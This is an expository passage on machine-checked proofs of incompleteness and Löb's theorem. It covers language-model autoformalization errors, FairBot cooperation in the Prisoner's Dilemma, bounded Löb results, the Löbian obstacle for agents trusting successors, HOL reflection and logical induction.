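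The work of checking definitions has not decreased to the same extent. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, used language models to turn a logic textbook into 85,000 lines of Lean. Experts still spent about six person-months on the project. They tracked over 600 issues and directly rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

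One mistake was in the definition of a rule that any mechanized incompleteness proof might need. The rule lets us infer "φ(x) for all x" from φ(y), provided that y does not occur in the hypotheses. Without this condition, we could assume y=0 and conclude that every number is 0. The textbook states the condition at the end of a long definition, and the model left it out. Lean accepted the definition because an unsound calculus can still be well defined. Later the model repeatedly failed to complete a proof that involved the rule, and a person traced the failure to the missing condition.

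An error of this kind eventually blocks a proof, so somebody has a reason to look for it. The weak verifier instead made the proof easier, and nothing in Agda's response suggested a problem. Feng and colleagues try to catch both kinds of error early by searching for counterexamples and degenerate cases before attempting proofs that depend on a definition. For thmT, such a search would have looked for an input that produces ⌜0=1⌝.

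Another precaution is to fix the definitions before the models start. In *Prove2Me* (2026), a platform for joint work by people and AI agents, people review the goal, its definitions and the main intermediate lemmas, while agents can add other theorems. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) applies the same idea to Turing machines. Its agents can revise their conjectures about what a machine does but cannot change the Lean definition of the machine or its starting configuration, so whatever they prove is at least about the right machine.

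*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a Lean definition that covered only the zero function, and points out that checking the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking the proof. This is also true of the second incompleteness theorem, but it helps less there because the definitions include an entire proof checker written in the object theory.

One can check such a definition by also proving that the provability predicate holds of exactly the codes of provable formulas. Paulson proved this for HF. The careless verifier fails this check because it accepts a proof of 0=1 even if the theory is consistent. Rosser's predicate passes, but it makes the second incompleteness theorem false, so an attempt to prove that theorem would fail.

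## Theorems about agents that reason about their own proofs

Some programs choose actions by searching for proofs about other programs or themselves. The incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem limit what such programs can prove, and sometimes determine how they behave. The main results about these programs differ in how much arithmetization a machine-checked proof would need.

| Result | What the proof uses |
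|---|---|
| Two programs cooperate because each can prove that the other will | D1 to D3 and the diagonal lemma |
| They still cooperate when the proofs have a length limit | D1 to D3 with explicit bounds on length |
| A program cannot in general trust a successor that relies on the same theory | Löb's theorem, but a way around it takes a stronger theory and often a definition of truth |
| A program that assigns probabilities to sentences trusts its own later probabilities | A theory that represents particular computations |

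### Cooperation from the laws of □

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

The game changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code before they choose. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself gets 2 points against a copy, and no other opponent can exploit it. But it defects if the opponent's code differs by even a comment. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a less fragile program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

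When two FairBots meet, each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". By the definition of FairBot, PA proves A↔□B and B↔□A. The proof that both cooperate then takes four steps.

1. PA proves □(A∧B) → (□A∧□B), by D1 and D2.
2. PA proves (□A∧□B) → (A∧B), because □B implies A and □A implies B.
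3. So PA proves □(A∧B) → (A∧B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A∧B.

Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. If the two programs are identical, A and B are the same sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability, like the sentence in Henkin's question. But the argument does not require identical code. The two FairBots can even use theories that contradict each other, such as PA+Con(PA) and PA+¬Con(PA), because each theory proves everything that PA proves.

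FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, although it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore define PrudentBot, which cooperates with an opponent only if

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+Con(PA) proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

The second test uses a stronger theory because of the second incompleteness theorem. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in PA. It therefore cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA+Con(PA) can.

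These definitions use only □ and the usual connectives, so we can calculate the moves in a Kripke model for GL. Let the worlds be 0, 1, 2 and so on, with each world having access to those with smaller numbers. □A is true at a world if A is true at all smaller ones, so every □A is true at world 0. For instance, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly where □⊥ is true, which is only at world 0. In this table, C and D stand for the first program's move.

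| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |

The last column gives the actual moves, and the other columns show what one has to assume to prove them. Adding Con(PA) to PA excludes world 0, which is enough to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. To prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, one must also exclude world 1 by assuming that PA+Con(PA) is consistent. If PrudentBot used plain PA for its second test, its row against itself would read C, D, D, D, so it would defect against its own copies.

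PrudentBot's reference to a third program is also unavoidable. Suppose a program bases its move only on what PA proves about the opponent's move against it. Barasz and colleagues show that if PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot. The program cannot distinguish the two opponents because PA proves that both cooperate with it.

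Two of the paper's authors also wrote a program that checks the results by computer. It is not a proof assistant.

### From formulas to programs

Saitou and Noguchi's Lean library supplies most of what a mechanized version of this cooperation theorem would need. Besides Löb's theorem, they proved a diagonal lemma for formulas with extra variables: for every formula θ(x,y), there is a formula F(y) such that T proves F(y) ↔ θ(⌜F⌝,y) for all y. To get FairBot, let θ(x,y) express "PA proves the sentence obtained by substituting the numeral of x into the formula with code y". F(y) then expresses that PA proves that the opponent with code y cooperates with F. After that, only the four steps above remain.

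The general theory of such agents needs one more lemma. Barasz and colleagues show that the move in each match is a solution of a fixed-point equation, and that any two solutions are equivalent. These solutions are sentences of arithmetic, but Saitou and Noguchi state their uniqueness theorem for modal formulas. The lemma needed here expresses uniqueness as an implication within GL, with the fixed-point equations for the two solutions as hypotheses. Theorems of GL carry over to PA, so this one would too. It looks like a small addition, since it is again a statement about finite Kripke models.

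FairBot is so far only a formula, and "FairBot cooperates" means that the formula is true. A real program that searches through all proofs in PA never stops if the proof it is looking for does not exist. T must also prove that the program does what the formula describes. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) takes □P→P directly from the definition of FairBot, where P is the sentence that FairBot cooperates with itself. For actual code, □P→P is a claim about a proof checker and a search procedure, so T must prove that the search finds every proof covered by Pr and that the program then cooperates.

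If the checker rejects some correct proofs, □P→P may fail, which would break the argument for cooperation. If it accepts some incorrect proofs, as Coquand's early verifier did, □P→P still holds and two FairBots still cooperate. But an opponent might exploit them by supplying code for which the checker accepts a bad proof of cooperation. A machine-checked proof that two FairBots cooperate would not rule this out.

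A second theorem should therefore state that FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues derive this from the assumption that PA proves only true sentences. If the opponent always halts, it is enough to assume that PA is consistent. When such an opponent defects, PA can prove by calculation that it defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent.

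### Proofs of limited length

A program that always finishes can search only a limited set of proofs. Barasz and colleagues stated that all their theorems also hold for such programs with the right parameters, and that logicians already knew bounded versions of Löb's theorem. Critch (2016) worked out a version for this purpose in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites a later version as published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

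Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters, and let FairBotₖ look only for such proofs. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies of FairBotₖ do when k is large. All of them either expected the programs to find no proof and defect, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

Their caution is understandable, because Löb's theorem is false for □ₖ with a fixed k. T can prove, case by case, that no text of up to k characters is a proof of ⊥. It therefore proves □ₖ⊥→⊥, and if Löb's theorem held for □ₖ, T would prove ⊥. Critch instead treats k as a variable.

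*Theorem.* Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If T proves, for all k, that p(k) holds whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then there is a number K such that T proves p(k) for all k>K.

If p(k) is ⊥ and f has no upper limit, the hypothesis amounts to T proving Con(T), so the theorem agrees with the second incompleteness theorem.

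The growth condition is f(k) ≻ E(O(lg k)), where lg is the logarithm to base 2. This means that for every constant c, f(k) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of E(c·lg k). The function E bounds the length of proofs about provability. If φ has a proof of k characters, then □ₖφ, the statement that φ has a proof of at most k characters, should itself have a proof of at most E(k) characters. Critch expects E to be linear for practical proof systems, in which case f only has to grow faster than lg k. For FairBotₖ, f(k) is k.

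The usual numerals, made of repeated S's, would violate the condition. In Saitou and Noguchi's coding, the numeral for the code of a k-character proof would have roughly 2ᵏ symbols. E would then grow exponentially, and E(c·lg k) would be about kᶜ, which is too much for FairBotₖ when c≥1. Critch therefore requires a theory that can write numbers in binary.

D1 to D3 also need new proofs, because each has to include the cost in characters.

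| Condition | Without lengths | With lengths |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | If T proves φ, it proves □φ | If φ has a proof of k characters, □ₖφ has one of E(k) characters |
| D2 | □(φ→ψ) → (□φ→□ψ) | If φ→ψ has a proof of a characters and φ one of b, then ψ has one of a+b+c |
| D3 | □φ → □□φ | If φ has a proof of k characters, □ₖφ has one of E(k) characters, and T proves this |

In D2, the constant c must be the same for all φ and ψ, so the theory needs a way to abbreviate long formulas. Otherwise, the length of the last line would depend on the length of ψ. The proof also uses a fourth fact, that if T proves "φ(k) for all k", then each particular φ(k) can be proved in only some multiple of lg k characters. This is because the general proof has a fixed length and the remaining characters are used to write down k.

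For example, let f(k)=k, g(k)=(lg k)² and h(k)=(lg k)³, and suppose E is linear. The diagonal lemma with a variable gives a formula ψ(k) that T proves equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". For large k, the argument in T runs as follows.

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters.
2. By D3, T can prove that ψ(k) has such a proof. This second proof takes at most E(g(k)) characters, which is less than h(k).
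3. By D2, used twice, T combines the two proofs into a proof of p(k). Its length is at most g(k)+h(k) plus a multiple of lg k, which is less than k.
4. By the hypothesis of the theorem, p(k) holds. Steps 1 to 4 therefore establish ψ(k).
5. This whole argument is a single proof that covers all large k. So each ψ(k) has a proof whose length is a multiple of lg k, which is eventually less than g(k).
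6. The supposition in step 1 is therefore true, and p(k) follows.

If p(k) is the statement that two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate, the hypothesis holds by the definition of FairBotₖ. The two copies cooperate for all large k because the proof they need grows much more slowly than the limit on their search.

Critch also proves this for two different programs with different limits m and n. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof of the other's cooperation, and must add an allowance G(ℓ) to its limit, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. The allowance must satisfy G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ), where f may now be any function that satisfies the growth condition and grows more slowly than k. If E is linear, we can take f(k)=(lg k)², so an allowance slightly above 6ℓ² is enough. The result doesn't cover PrudentBot, because PrudentBot has a second test.

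The theorem does not give the size of K, and it concerns the length of proofs, not the time needed to find them. With an alphabet of 100 characters, a search through all texts of length k would have to check 100ᵏ of them.

Critch only sketches the proof of the bounded D2 and defines E as a function large enough for D1 and D3. A mechanized proof would have to show that a suitable E exists and satisfies the growth condition, which means repeating the long induction for D3 while counting characters. Saitou and Noguchi's method might still work, because coded proofs in a model are elements whose length one can define and estimate. The method does not construct the general proof in step 5, but this does not matter because the length of that proof only has to be some fixed number. Calculating K, however, would require the proof itself.

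The library's predicate for proofs with Gödel numbers below f(e) resembles □ₖ, except that e is a particular number and k has to be a variable. Saitou and Noguchi consider their results on proof size a first step towards studying feasible proofs.

### Trusting a successor

Suppose a program acts only when T proves that the action is safe, and one of its possible actions is to replace itself with a successor that follows the same rule. An agent tiles itself if it can approve such a successor, and the successor can approve another. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) traces the study of such agents to a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. The difficulty that Löb's theorem causes for these agents is called the Löbian obstacle, which LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes as the inability to establish trust by proof.

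The obstacle follows in a few lines. Let Safe(b) express that action b is safe. To approve the successor, the program must prove in T that whatever the successor does is safe. It cannot predict the successor's actions in detail, but it knows that the successor will do b only if T proves Safe(b). It therefore needs T to prove

□Safe(b) → Safe(b)

for every action b that the successor might consider. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T already proves Safe(b). So the program would have to establish in advance that all of these actions are safe, which defeats the purpose of leaving the decision to the successor. If some action is provably unsafe, T would also prove ¬□Safe(b), which is impossible if T is consistent.

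Mechanizing the obstacle itself requires only Löb's theorem, but mechanizing a way around it requires more. One option is to give the successor a weaker theory. Suppose the program uses T+Con(T) and the successor uses T, and that Safe(b) states that a forbidden event never happens, so that its negation is a Σ1 sentence. T+Con(T) then proves □Safe(b)→Safe(b). If Safe(b) had a proof in T but were false, its negation would be a true Σ1 sentence. By the general theorem behind D3, T would also prove the negation and so would be inconsistent. The Lean library already contains all the results used in this argument.

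But the successor no longer has Con(T), so it cannot approve a successor of its own in the same way. A program that starts with ten consistency axioms, each for the theory before it, can guarantee only ten generations. If the safety claim is not the negation of a Σ1 sentence, Con(T) may not be enough, and the program then needs stronger reflection principles. It can assume these as axioms. The standard way to prove them for a weaker theory is to define truth for the relevant class of sentences, which requires the partial truth predicates that Lean still lacks.

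### Reflection in HOL

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) mechanized a form of this trust in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. They distinguish outer HOL, the logic of the proof assistant, from inner HOL, a copy of it defined inside HOL4. Their program proves theorems of the form "if inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then φ", where φ is a statement of outer HOL.

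The first part of the proof comes from earlier work by Kumar and others, which established that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that this work also showed that a model of set theory yields a model of HOL. The second part, which is new, is a particular model in which ⌜φ⌝ is true exactly when φ is. Each symbol must have the same meaning in this model as in outer HOL. For example, the inner symbol for "the next number" must denote a copy of the outer function. The program proves this correspondence for the parts of φ first and then combines the results. It consists of about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.

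The second incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent theory of this kind can prove such a principle for itself. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, an infinite size large enough to provide a model of set theory. Inner HOL lacks this assumption, so they can't simply use the principle again there.

Their example is an operating system that can replace itself with a new version. If every version has to keep the same replacement mechanism, the principle is needed only once. If new versions may change the mechanism as well, each must be able to trust the next. To allow this, Fallenstein and Kumar use a technique called model polymorphism. Let Safe(t,v) mean that version v, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Let L(t) mean, roughly, that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before.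 The initial version v₀ accepts a new version v only with a proof of

L(t) → Safe(t,v), for all t.

The argument for the safety of v₀ then runs:

1. Suppose v₀ accepts v. Inner HOL therefore proves L(t) → Safe(t,v) for all t.
2. The reflection theorem turns this into L(t+1) → Safe(t,v), for all t. The assumption becomes stronger by one cardinal, because outer HOL needs a model in which L(t) is true.
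3. If every version that v₀ accepts is safe for t updates, then v₀ is safe for t+1. So L(t+1) → Safe(t+1,v₀), for all t.
4. Someone verifies Safe(0,v₀) directly, which gives L(t) → Safe(t,v₀) for all t.

The last line has the same form as the statement that v₀ requires of new versions. A later version can use the same argument for its own successors, so the rule does not weaken from one generation to the next. The extra cardinal in step 2 allows the extra update in step 3. To conclude that v₀ is safe for any number of updates, one must still assume L(t) for every t. This assumption follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, which set theorists often assume.

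Fallenstein and Kumar mechanized the reflection theorem but left its application to an actual self-modifying system for future work. They compare their approach with Milawa, a theorem prover that accepts a new version of its proof checker only with a proof that the old version could already prove everything the new one can. This proof concerns only provability, so it needs no model and no inaccessible cardinals. But because every new version must meet this requirement, none can prove more than the original. With their HOL approach, a new checker could use stronger axioms if someone proved it sound.

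### Probabilities instead of proofs

The obstacle comes from requiring a proof that the successor is right. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although Armstrong did not prove that such agents tile.

*Logical Induction* (2016) proves a form of self-trust for programs called logical inductors. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them over time while a separate process lists theorems. By definition, no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited gains from these probabilities at limited risk. According to the theorem, if a logical inductor's probability for φ is conditioned on its future probability for φ being above 95%, the result is roughly at least 95%, even if its current probability for φ is low.

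Self-reference limits how exact this trust can be. Let φₙ be the sentence "at a certain later stage, the probability of φₙ will be below 0.5". If that probability is exactly 0.5, φₙ is false, so a logical inductor gives φₙ a very low probability conditional on that exact value. But if the condition is only that the future probability is extremely close to 0.5, the inductor gives φₙ a probability of about 0.5. The self-trust theorem therefore conditions on future probabilities with only limited precision, a restriction that *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) also emphasizes.

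Stating such results requires a theory that represents the computation of the probabilities. Since each φₙ is about the result of one particular computation, rather than about arbitrary proofs as D2 and D3 are, it may be enough for the theory to prove what each computation returns. Kirst and Peters obtained this kind of representation in Coq from Church's thesis, with almost no coding. A mechanized proof would then consist mainly of arguments about probabilities and betting strategies.

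For agents that choose actions by expected utility, Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results. These concern decisions as well as beliefs.

### Assuming the conditions or building the predicate

To mechanize a theorem about agents, one can either assume D1 to D3 or construct a predicate that satisfies them. Assuming them is much less work, but there may be no predicate of the intended kind that satisfies them.

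The length limit gives a simple example. Suppose we ignore the bookkeeping and assume the diagonal lemma and D1 to D3 for □ₖ with a fixed k. We can then prove Löb's theorem and use it to prove that two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate, and Lean would accept the proof. But D1 is false for □ₖ, because T has theorems whose shortest proofs have more than k characters. No consistent T satisfies the assumptions if □ₖ has its intended meaning, so we can't conclude anything about the programs from the proof.

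Writing D1 as an implication also assumes too much. Suppose T proves φ→□φ for every φ, and let G be the sentence for which T proves G↔¬□G.

1. T proves G→□G by the assumption and G→¬□G by the choice of G, so it proves ¬G.
2. Since ¬G is equivalent to □G, T also proves □G.
3. By D1, T proves □¬G, and by D2 it then proves □⊥.

So T proves its own inconsistency. Some consistent theories meet the assumption, such as PA+¬Con(PA), which proves □φ for every φ. The theory therefore has to satisfy the conditions and also be one that the agent could sensibly use.

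The work of Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein in Agda lies between these two approaches. They submitted their paper, *Löb’s Theorem*, to a functional programming conference in 2016, according to Gross's *Drafts*. They define a small language whose terms are proofs, instead of coding formulas as numbers. A statement is a type, a proof of it is a program of that type, and □X is the type of syntax trees for programs of type X. Every tree carries its type, so every tree represents a proof.

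A program of type □X→X is then an interpreter, which takes the code of a program and produces its result. By Löb's theorem, a language of this kind in which every program finishes cannot contain an interpreter for all of its own programs, because □⊥→⊥ would then give a proof of ⊥.

The paper contains three versions of Löb's theorem:

- The shortest makes Löb's theorem itself a rule of the language and shows in 12 lines that this is consistent.
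- The next takes about 100 lines and derives the theorem from a rule that provides self-referential types, which play the part of the diagonal lemma.
- The last constructs these types from an operation that turns a piece of syntax into a quotation of it.

The 100-line version also assumes D1, D2 and D3, through corresponding rules in the language. But Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein interpret the whole language in Agda, which shows that the rules are consistent relative to Agda. This answers the main objection to assuming the conditions, though it doesn't establish them for PA or any other theory that has to represent its own proofs using only numbers.

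*Löb’s Theorem* also defines FairBot in a richer version of the language, and an appendix gives a simple proof that a variant of it cooperates with itself. These bots output a statement that is true if the bot cooperates. A program that makes a move would also need a limited search for proofs, which the paper leaves out.

It makes sense to prove theorems that use only the laws of □ from conditions D1–D3 and then apply them to the predicate in Lean, since that predicate satisfies all three conditions for PA. Results about bounded proofs could likewise start from the bounded conditions, but they would remain conditional until someone constructs a predicate with a suitable function E. Assumed conditions are not enough for a program that will run, because the theorem has to be about the proof checker in the program's code.
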